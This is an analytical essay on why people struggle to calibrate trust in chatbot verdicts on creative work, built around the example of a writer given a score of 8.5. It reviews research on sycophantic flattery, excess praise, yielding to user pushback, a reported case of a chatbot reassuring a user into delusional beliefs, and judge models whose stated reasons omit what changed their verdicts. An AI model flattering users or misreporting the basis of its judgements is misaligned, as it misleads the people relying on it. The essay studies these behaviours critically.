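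In the experiments that Lee and See reviewed, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large constant one. They explain that people can learn to work around a constant fault. An operator whose pump always delivers 20% too little can set it higher. They also report that people who know about a fault beforehand will still rely on the automation.

In the averaging example, the 1.5 points are the large constant fault and the 0.8 is the small unpredictable one. The constant fault accounts for 78% of a single score's expected squared error, but a writer who knew about it could subtract 1.5. Someone who asks once notices neither fault, because they would need a second run to see the variation and a panel to see the constant error. The operators in those experiments, by contrast, used the same machine long enough to see how it went wrong.

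A writer who asked several times would discover only that the scores vary. If Lee and See's finding applies to chatbots, the writer might then lose trust in the chatbot because of this less serious fault. Averaging the scores could restore that trust, even though the average would still be about 1.5 points too high.

### When people see several answers

Experiments have tested what happens when people do see the variation, but mostly with factual questions. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people to read one, two or three AI-generated passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom, and others Germany. People who saw conflicting passages thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. These effects were strongest with two passages. When the researchers estimated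 the effects for AI systems of different accuracy, showing three passages lowered both people's opinion of the AI and their understanding.

That experiment measured opinions and comprehension, not whether people acted on the answers. A lower opinion of the AI might make people less likely to accept its wrong answers, but it might also lead them to reject correct ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI responses. They relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. But the contradictions were within a single response, and only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained any. The researchers hadn't added these contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed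 from the others in other ways. They also didn't test contradictory explanations for correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether inconsistency reduces reliance on those too.

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 university participants either one or ten GPT-4 answers to the same question, generated at temperature 1. Seeing ten answers had no significant effect on trust ratings, though with so few participants, the study could easily have missed an effect. In interviews, some participants said disagreement among the answers made them doubt the model. One thought varied answers showed how knowledgeable the model was, and another found them lifelike.

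Several participants treated agreement between answers as evidence that the answers were correct. One said that after getting the same main answer repeatedly, "I wouldn't even check Google." This could be a serious mistake for verdicts on quality. DeepSeek's repeated rankings of the physics essays had a correlation of about 0.85 with each other, but only about 0.1 with the human ranking.

The four participants who asked for advice on work-life balance were closest to the short-story writer's situation, since their question had no single correct answer. Swoopes and colleagues found that this group welcomed disagreement more. One participant said that seeing more answers increased their trust because they could always find one they approved of. Choosing answers this way is risky for a writer who wants a high score. In the averaging example, a writer who asked three times and kept the highest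 score would get about 9.2 on average for a story the experts would score 7.0.

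## Fluent prose, stated reasons and stated confidence

The short-story writer usually sees only one reply, which contains a score of 8.5, some fluent sentences about the dialogue, a few reasons and perhaps a statement of the chatbot's confidence. The fluency, reasons and stated confidence could help the writer judge how far to trust the verdict if they varied with its accuracy. Most experiments testing this used factual or exam questions, though one had language models judge stories.

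### Trust and surface features

Lee and See report that people's trust in a system often depends on features not obviously related to what it can do. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on factors such as its response speed, a listed physical address and photographs of the organisation. A formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. Pilots were also more likely to follow a decision aid blindly when its advice included detailed pictures.

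Good prose is a reasonable cue to a person's judgement, since someone who can write a perceptive page about dialogue has usually read a lot of fiction. But a language model writes fluently about almost everything, including subjects on which its judgement is poor, so its fluency can't help a user tell a good verdict from a bad one. People may rely on such cues more when the material is difficult. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, had people evaluate several chatbots' answers over three rounds, and found that participants depended more on surface cues as the tasks became denser.

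Lee and See discuss a proposal to give computers the social cues of face-to-face conversation so that people would trust them. They warn that people might then attribute human characteristics to the machine and expect too much of it. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust, and to "carefully evaluate any anthropomorphizing of the automation". They were thinking mainly of synthetic speech, but the warning also applies to text. A writer who receives a reply that reads like an editor's letter may assume that the chatbot has compared the story with hundreds of other submissions, as an editor would have.

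Surface features can help if designers make them vary with reliability. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, the brightness of a display showed how reliable each source of information was, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. A chatbot could similarly use more hesitant wording when its answer is more likely to be wrong.

### What people infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested the effects of ordinary and hesitant wording. They had 301 people in the United States read language models' answers, with explanations, and estimate the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the models' confidence, which participants couldn't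 see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false.

People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and participants had no way of knowing this.

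That can't explain why people were also poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and telling them apart perfectly would score 1.

| Model | Its own confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
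| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not clearly better at spotting wrong answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each one began by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The explanations were long, short, or just that statement and the answer. People's confidence rose with the certainty of the wording and with length, although longer explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty. Even the long explanations had a median length of at most 115 words,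 which is short for a critique of a story.

The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. To estimate the effect of matching them, the researchers kept only the responses where the two happened to match, such as "I am not sure" before an answer with a low probability. In these cases, people made more accurate estimates and were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

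However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across those experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Honest wording could help them recognise a doubtful answer, but they had no better answer to replace it with. A writer who learned that the 8.5 was doubtful would have the same problem, though they could still decide not to pay the fee.

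Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations may sound more certain than its probabilities justify. Developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed explanations. A model may also generate whatever text best fits the answer it has already given. If so, a chatbot that starts its reply with a score of 8.5 will tend to give reasons that fit that score, even if it could easily have started with a 7.

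These models are now old, as are those in some newer studies. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Explanations of wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used a more recent model, DeepSeek R1. They showed high-school graduates the model's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not enough to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they correctly judged right or wrong. There were five groups of 25 people.

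| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| The model's reasoning before it answered | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

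In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw any kind of explanation were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The model's full reasoning helped as much as arguments for and against did, and only the one-sided argument made people more likely to accept wrong answers. These results don't quite support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped and that the other explanations were persuasive but not informative. False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and lowest with two-sided arguments, at 40.9%.

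The differences are also uncertain. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap between 54.2% and 46.9% is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance.

The study also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Among people who saw the model's full reasoning, those who said it had helped accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People were much more likely to accept an answer when they felt they understood it, but they were not better at judging it. A writer who feels that the reply explains the 8.5 should be careful about treating that feeling as evidence for the score.

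### Why a stated reason doesn't reveal the process

Lee and See list process, meaning how a machine works, as one basis for trust, and they recommend showing operators the machine's intermediate results in a form they can understand. A chatbot generates its reasons in the same way as its score, and those reasons may leave out something that changed the verdict. They still look like intermediate results, as if the model had first identified the sharp dialogue and the rushed ending and then worked out a score.

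In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, chose the better text in each of 100 pairs of stories or other creative writing and 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, giving a short reason each time. The researchers added an invented label to each text, such as 2025 or 1950 as the year it was written, then swapped the labels and asked again. A model that judged only the writing would have made the same choice both times.

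Swapping the labels changed how often a model chose the first text by about 23 percentage points for creative writing and 18 for factual answers, averaged across all labels and models. The models' reasons mentioned the label about 2% of the time for creative writing and 10% for factual answers. Labels for date and education often had large effects, while those for gender and ethnicity had little effect.

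These averages include many cases where the label made no difference, so they don't show how often a model's stated reasons left out a label that had changed its verdict. Claude 3 Haiku's results are clearer. When the researchers swapped the date labels on the stories, the rate at which it chose the first one changed by 71 percentage points. At least 71 of its 100 verdicts must have changed, yet it never mentioned the date in its reasons. GPT-4o's rate changed by 16 points, and it didn't mention the date either.

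Newer models may be better at ignoring irrelevant labels or at mentioning them. The labels were also artificial, since few people tell a chatbot that their story dates from 1950. But people do mention that a story is a first draft, or that they have a degree in creative writing. Such details, and signs that the user is hoping for praise, could affect the score without appearing in the reasons.

Showing users the working that a model generates before it answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary of it, and cite research suggesting that even the full version can be an unreliable guide to how a model reached its answer.

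The reason a chatbot gives for a score can be true of the story even if it doesn't explain how the chatbot reached the score. If the chatbot gives a story 8.5 and cites its sharp dialogue, the dialogue may be sharp even though something else determined the score. The writer then learns something about the dialogue, but not why the score is 8.5 or whether the method that produced it was any good.

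### Labels and trust in machine-written text

People's trust depends on labels too. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people without a medical background how much they trusted answers to health questions. Professionals wrote some of the answers, and GPT-4o wrote the others. The researchers labelled each answer as human-written or AI-generated, regardless of its actual source. The table shows the average ratings out of 5.

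| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' answers | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o's answers | 3.92 | 3.78 |

People trusted answers more when they were labelled as human than when they were labelled as AI (3.80 against 3.67 on average). But they trusted answers written by GPT-4o more than those written by professionals (3.85 against 3.62). Eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, showed both preferences when they rated answers in the same way. Using a model to judge whether a text is trustworthy would therefore not remove the effect of the label.

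Chatbot users know the reply comes from a machine, so in effect it always has the AI label. This may make them a little more careful, since eye-tracking showed that participants looked at an answer's text more when it had that label. But the label reduced trust by less than GPT-4o's writing increased it. With accurate labels on both, GPT-4o's answers scored 3.78 and the professionals' scored 3.67.

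The study measured trust, not accuracy, so GPT-4o's answers may have deserved their higher ratings. It also concerned health information, and a writer might react differently to an opinion about their own story, especially if they think judging fiction requires human experience.

### What "90% sure" could mean

A chatbot can also state how confident it is, which for a factual question is a claim about how likely the answer is to be correct. Confidence in a verdict on quality can be read the same way only after someone has decided what would count as a correct verdict.

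Suppose the chatbot says it is 90% sure the story deserves an 8.5. The writer might take this to mean that the chatbot would give a similar score if asked again, that experienced editors would agree, or that the story will probably make the contest's shortlist. These outcomes could have very different probabilities. The chatbot might score the story between 8 and 9 in 90% of new chats, while only 30% of editors would do so. If the contest shortlists 10 of 200 entries, an average entry has a 5% chance.

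A more useful claim would be a 90% chance that at least three of five editors would call the story ready to submit. Researchers could test claims like this by collecting editors' opinions on many stories, but nobody seems to have published such a test. Until someone does, users have no good reason to treat a stated confidence of 90% as a real probability.

The model's internal probabilities wouldn't solve the problem either. The 60% it assigned to an "8" in the earlier example is the chance that it will write an 8, not the chance that an expert would agree.

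Stated confidence can be a poor guide even to whether factual answers are correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o and Gemma 4, and mainly found that the confidence they reported tracked their commitment to an answer more than its correctness.

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, and models differ greatly in how often they do this. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the factual questions that a model doesn't answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The firm calls this the hallucination rate. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort in November (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026) and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October.

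A high rate doesn't mean that a model has little factual knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra came second only to Claude Fable 5.2 for the share of questions it answered correctly. An invented example shows why the rate still matters. Two models each face 100 questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 24 | 16 | 71% |
| Model B | 50 | 2 | 48 | 96% |

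Model A gives more correct answers, but a user has more reason to trust an answer from Model B. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, the firm also publishes an index that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise declining to answer. If the index subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, Model B would score 48 and Model A 36.

A user who saw one answer from each model might not notice any difference in tone, so they would need to know these rates beforehand. Even then, the rates would be weak evidence about verdicts on quality, because a model that declines to give the date of an obscure battle may still score every story it receives.

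### Reasons that a user can check

Explanations can improve people's decisions. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about evaluating trust, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%. This doesn't show that the volunteers could spot the model's mistakes, because any persuasive explanation will improve accuracy if the model is usually right.

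A better argument for giving reasons is that users can check some of them for themselves. Suppose the chatbot tells the writer that the narrator quotes a letter two scenes before it arrives. The writer can compare the two passages in a couple of minutes. Finding the mistake without help might take an hour of rereading, and the writer could still miss it. It doesn't matter how the model produced the comment, because the evidence is in the story.

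To check a comment that the pace drops in the middle, the writer would have to judge the story's pace, which is part of what they asked the chatbot to do.

A reason helps someone evaluate a verdict only if checking the reason takes less time or skill than judging the work afresh. If the writer would have to pay a professional reader $60 to judge the story, and would need the same reader to check the comment about pace, the comment saves them nothing. In the earlier formula for whether a check is worthwhile, a precise, checkable reason raises q, the chance of catching a mistake, and lowers c, the effort of checking.

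For verdicts on quality, this condition rests more on argument than on experiments, though research on other tasks gives it some support. *In Search of Verifiability*, a 2024 paper by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld cited by Palod and colleagues, argues that explanations rarely help people and AI do better together than either would alone.

Palod's own results may also fit. When participants said they couldn't solve a problem, they judged 46.7% of the answers correctly if they saw only the answer, and 58.9% if they also saw the model's full reasoning. Perhaps they could check some steps of a solution they couldn't have found themselves, though the study didn't test this.

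Criticism is often easier to check than praise. A writer can quickly confirm a continuity error by looking at the passage, but would have to check the whole story to confirm that it has none. Similarly, a founder can easily verify a chatbot's claim that the costs in a business plan don't add up, but not its claim that the plan has no serious weaknesses. A verdict of "ready to submit" depends on many claims that nothing is wrong, as well as on judgements of voice and pace. The chatbot could therefore give the writer good reasons to fix the letter but very little reason to believe its score of 8.5.

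One successful check may also lead the writer to trust the whole reply, even though spotting a misplaced letter and judging a story's chances are different tasks.

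## Verdicts that depend on who is asking

Suppose the short-story writer mentions, when pasting in the story, that they spent two years on it and are proud of it. The chatbot's 8.5 may be higher because of that remark. Unlike a fuel gauge's reading, a chatbot's verdict can be affected by the user's hopes, which can also affect how the user interprets the verdict.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users, flatter them or spare their feelings at the expense of accuracy. Some tests of sycophancy look at feedback on the quality of work such as poems and arguments, but most experiments on how it affects people use opinions, personal disputes or economic decisions.

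### Why a chatbot differs from a gauge

Lee and See argue that trust between a person and a machine lacks the mutual awareness found in trust between people. Two people who work together each have some awareness of the other's behaviour, intentions and trust, and may act differently because of how the other sees them. Lee and See cite an experiment with a simulated pasteurisation plant, in which operators could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, though the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Operators' beliefs about how others saw them affected whether they handed the pump to the supposed colleague, but not whether they handed it to the machine.

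A language model weakens this contrast even if it has no awareness of the user. It computes each reply from the whole conversation, which often shows what the user hopes to hear. The score comes from both the story and the remark about two years of work, so the writer can't tell how much of an 8.5 is due to the remark.

This complicates purpose as a basis of trust, because a company may want its chatbot to be both accurate and pleasant enough that people come back. Both aims favour a high score for a good story, but they conflict when the story is weak. A writer who knows that the company designed the chatbot to be helpful still can't tell which aim will affect the score more.

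### The same work with a different introduction

Researchers test for this by asking a model for feedback on the same work twice, once with no comment and once after the user has said something about it. Naveed and Fain (2026) ran this test in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* on GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, using poems, arguments and mathematical work. GPT-4o then judged which feedback was more positive, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the user's statement made the feedback more positive, excluding ties. If the statement had no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

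| What the user said about the work | Default model | Model told to be objective |
|---|---|---|
| They really liked it | 94.7% | 65.2% |
| They wrote it | 79.5% | 64.4% |
| They did not write it | 45.6% | 48.0% |
| They really disliked it | 2.2% | 7.1% |

The default model's feedback almost always moved towards the user's opinion of the work, whether good or bad. The feedback also became more positive when the user claimed to be the author, though less consistently. Telling the model to judge the work on its merits greatly reduced the effect of the user liking it but barely changed the effect of the user disliking it.

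These percentages show the direction of the change but not its size. Feedback could count as more positive because it added one kinder adjective or because it left out a serious criticism. Still, a writer can produce the effect without separately claiming authorship, since asking "is my story good enough?" already claims it.

A memory feature can supply similar cues without the user typing them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the user. A long passage of general analysis slightly lowered it. The models seem to respond to personal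 context in general, as well as to the user's own views.

### Praise beyond what the work warrants

More positive feedback isn't necessarily less accurate, because the feedback without any comment may have been too harsh. To show that praise is excessive, researchers need an estimate of how much the work deserves. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, define excess praise as

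excess = max(0, P − W)

Here P is the amount of praise in the reply, added up sentence by sentence, and W is the amount the situation warrants. W rises with the quality of the person's contribution and falls with the ability expected of them. Strong praise for solving a simple sum may suit a five-year-old but would be excessive for an engineer. The full measure makes this calculation separately for praise of the person, their effort and the result, then combines the three. A reply with too little praise has an excess of zero, so the measure can't detect unfair harshness.

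By this measure, excess praise appeared in 15.1% of GPT-5.4's replies, 12.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, 29.0% of Qwen3 30B's and 32.3% of DeepSeek V4 Flash's. These averages depend heavily on the mix of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 41.9% on moral reasoning and 0.3% on chemistry. When people labelled a sample of its replies directly, the rates were 29.6% and 5.7%.

None of the tasks involved fiction, but moral reasoning resembles it more than chemistry does, because a good answer is harder to define. Another task used sentences that sound profound but mean very little, such as "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance". Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the tension between "jumble" and "balance" "genuinely interesting". A story with a vague, portentous ending might get similar praise.

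Praise also rose much less than merit did. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted replies into ten groups by how much praise the situation warranted. For GPT-5.4, average warranted praise rose from 0.04 in the lowest group to 8.12 in the highest, while average actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. Someone who judged work by the amount of praise it received would have some idea which work was better, but would greatly underestimate the differences.

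Asking for an opinion made excess praise more common. When the researchers added "What do you think?" to the same contribution, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 10.0% to 13.9%, Qwen3 30B's from 20.4% to 37.7%, and GPT-5.4's from 7.1% to 15.2%. GPT-5.4's two rates average 11.2%, but its reported overall rate is 15.1%, so at least one of these three figures may be wrong.

How much praise is too much depends partly on values. Two experienced schoolteachers who labelled replies without training in the method agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.581) and less with the researchers (0.454 on average). A stricter or more generous standard would change the exact rates, but seems less likely to remove the gap between moral reasoning and chemistry.

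### How training can produce sycophancy

The usual explanation is that models are trained to win human approval. Developers show people two replies to the same request, record which one they prefer, and train the model to produce replies of the preferred kind. This can turn a slight preference among people into a strong tendency in the model. If people chose a flattering critique over an accurate one 55% of the time, a model that learned to maximise its chance of being chosen would flatter every time, because the flattering critique would always be more likely to be chosen.

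According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o released on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company blamed the behavior on giving too much weight to immediate feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o several times since, so the episode is better evidence of what causes sycophancy than of how today's chatbots behave.

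People's preference for agreement is weaker than this explanation suggests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human preferences. In one collected by Anthropic, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, collected from five countries, the figures were nearly equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. One category covered claims about the user's own actions or work that no one could verify, which is probably the closest category to a story's quality. There, people favored the more agreeable reply by about 8 percentage points in two of the datasets and slightly favored the less agreeable one in the third.

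Sycophancy can also appear before developers train a model on preferences. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. The models learned to predict text, then learned from example conversations, then learned from preferences. After the second stage, they already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

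Large commercial models may develop differently, and the GPT-4o update suggests that feedback from users can make sycophancy much worse. Human approval could also be an indirect cause if earlier chatbots trained on human preferences wrote some of the example conversations. But Yang and colleagues' results put more of the responsibility on developers, who choose the examples, so the writer can't blame a flattering score entirely on other users' taste for flattery.

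### When the user objects

Suppose a chatbot gives a story a 7, the writer replies that the ending is stronger than that, and the chatbot raises the score to 8. The change may be justified if the writer pointed out a clue that the chatbot had missed, but it probably isn't if the writer only expressed disappointment.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, separated giving in to a user from correcting a mistake in four small open models, using questions with correct answers. After a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. The models switched to a wrong answer 17.1% to 73.6% of the time, depending on the model. When they had answered wrongly and the user supplied a reference note, the models corrected themselves 53.7% to 64.1% of the time.

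Training the models to resist unsupported objections often made them worse at using good evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected itself when given evidence also fell, by about 50 points. So a chatbot that never changes its verdict isn't necessarily more trustworthy than one that gives in too easily.

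When a chatbot changes its answer to a factual question, researchers can tell whether the change was justified because they know the correct answer. A writer who argues for a higher score and gets it has no correct score to check against, so they can't tell whether their argument was good.

### A more accurate chatbot that people liked less

Naveed and Fain also tested how people respond to different levels of sycophancy. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four personas. The objective persona was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona was supportive and criticised gently, and the hard-sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy. The default persona had no special instructions.

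A simulated user then repeatedly challenged each persona's answers to factual questions. The objective persona's final accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for the soft-sycophantic persona and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic one. On a general test without pressure, all four scored between 53% and 55%. The instructions had changed how the model responded to pressure but had little effect on its general knowledge.

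In the first of two studies with people, 200 participants each discussed three policy questions with one persona, including whether a four-day week should become standard. They rated the objective persona less respectful and less satisfying than any other. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, while the default averaged 4.41 and 4.26. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the default on any of these measures, perhaps because the default was already agreeable.

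In this experiment, people trusted the default more than the persona that was more accurate under pressure, which is the reverse of calibrated trust. But they could not see that difference in accuracy, because the policy questions had no correct answers. The instructions also affected tone, so participants may have disliked how the objective persona disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

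The persona made no detectable difference to how often people changed their opinions, which happened in about 37% of discussions. It may have affected their confidence, which fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the default.

The second study was closer to the short-story writer's situation. Another 198 participants wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. They drafted each email alone, asked their assigned persona for feedback at least twice, and revised the draft. A language model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which persona had given the feedback or whether a draft was the first or the last.

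The emails improved by an average of 0.296 points. The gain was largest with the objective persona (0.337) and smallest with the hard-sycophantic one (0.239). After adjusting for the quality of the first drafts, Naveed and Fain detected no difference in final quality.

That result does not rule out a modest benefit. The objective persona's emails scored 0.027 points higher than the default's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.126 to 0.179. The top of that range is about 60% of the average improvement. Human graders might also have detected differences that the language model did not. The participants wanted help with revising, which a flattering chatbot can still provide. A reply can suggest a good change to a story's ending and also give the story a score that leads the writer to pay to enter a contest it has little chance of winning.

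### A supposed mathematical breakthrough

Flattering verdicts have sometimes had much more serious consequences. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* describes Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. In May 2025, he spent 300 hours over 21 days in a conversation with ChatGPT that began with an ordinary question about maths. He came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could bring down the internet and power a levitation beam.

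Brooks had doubts and asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him each time. He finally described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. Brooks is now suing OpenAI, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026).

Each time he checked, ChatGPT's answer depended on a conversation in which it had already endorsed the theory many times, so his 50 checks were not as independent as verdicts from 50 separate chats. Longreads' *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here's How It Happens* (2025) reports a similar explanation from Amanda Askell, who works on the behaviour of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. She said chatbots can have trouble recognising that a long conversation has become absurd. Gemini started with a new conversation, but it was also a different model, so the case can't show which difference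 mattered more.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied conversations of this kind from 19 people. Nine of the 19 logs contained novel pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel. Across all the logs, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. In one message, a chatbot described an idea as the kind that becomes worth billions of dollars.

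These figures don't describe typical users. The participants or their families had reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many participants came from a support group, journalists referred some, and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. Without a comparison group, the study can't show how often chatbots make such claims to other people, or how much the claims contributed to the harm. A language model did most of the labelling, and its labels agreed moderately with human labels.

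### How much people's decisions change

In most conversations, a chatbot's useful information may outweigh its flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on topics such as investments, donations and public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it.

The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet talking to it narrowed the gap between people with opposite initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82.3% had expected the gap to grow. On tasks with correct answers, the chatbot also made people slightly more accurate. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that even a biased set of arguments can include something the person hadn't considered.

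When they instructed the chatbot to be more sycophantic, it no longer brought people closer, but it didn't leave them significantly further apart than people who had no chatbot. Participants also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) found that most people chose a sycophantic chatbot over more balanced ones because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood. Together with Naveed and Fain's ratings, these results suggest that people like some flattery but don't necessarily want more than chatbots already give them.

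In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a chatbot discussing an investment gave some arguments against the user's leaning, and these could change the user's mind. A writer who asks for a score and looks only at the 8.5 gets no such arguments, so nothing offsets the score if it is too high.

Knowing about sycophancy may not help much either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal dispute with a chatbot instructed to take their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, matching it somewhat better to the chatbot's objectivity, but had no reliable effect on how right they thought they had been or on their willingness to repair the relationship.

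### Asking for a harsh verdict

Some people notice that a chatbot is flattering them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied Reddit discussions and found users who had pretended to be someone else or submitted ideas they knew to be bad. One startup founder reported that ChatGPT had supported even deliberately weak business proposals. An obvious response is to tell the chatbot to be brutally honest.

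Asking a chatbot to be harsh can change the tone of its feedback. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), prompts against sycophancy generally made critiques of mathematics, arguments and poems less positive. But the test counted any fall in positivity as an improvement, so a model that condemned everything would have got the best possible result. Asking for harshness also reveals what the user wants to hear. In Naveed and Fain's test, a stated dislike of the work almost always made the feedback more negative, even when the model was instructed to be objective. A user who hides who wrote the story would remove one source of bias but may introduce another by asking for a brutal verdict.

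Suppose experts would give one story a 7 and another a 4. A chatbot scores them 8.5 and 8 when asked in the ordinary way, and 5.5 and 5 when asked to be brutal. The brutal scores are closer to the experts' on average, but they still put the good story only half a point above the weak one. The good story's writer, who would have entered a contest because of the 8.5, might now decide against entering because the 5.5 seems more honest.

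## Why using a chatbot does not teach a non-expert how good its verdicts are

Nobody seems to have followed non-experts for long enough to see whether their trust in a chatbot's verdicts on quality becomes more accurate. A short-story writer might expect to learn how far to trust a chatbot's 8.5 by using the chatbot for a year, and researchers often make the same assumption. According to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), calibrated trust requires an up-to-date view of a system's reliability, which people refine through ongoing interaction. The experiments behind this idea mostly used simulated industrial plants, where operators could see what the machine did.

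### How trust and reliance affect each other

Lee and See describe trust and reliance as a loop. People use a machine they trust, using it lets them see how it performs, and what they see changes their trust and therefore their later use. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises the usual pattern, in which trust rises after a machine succeeds and falls after it fails.

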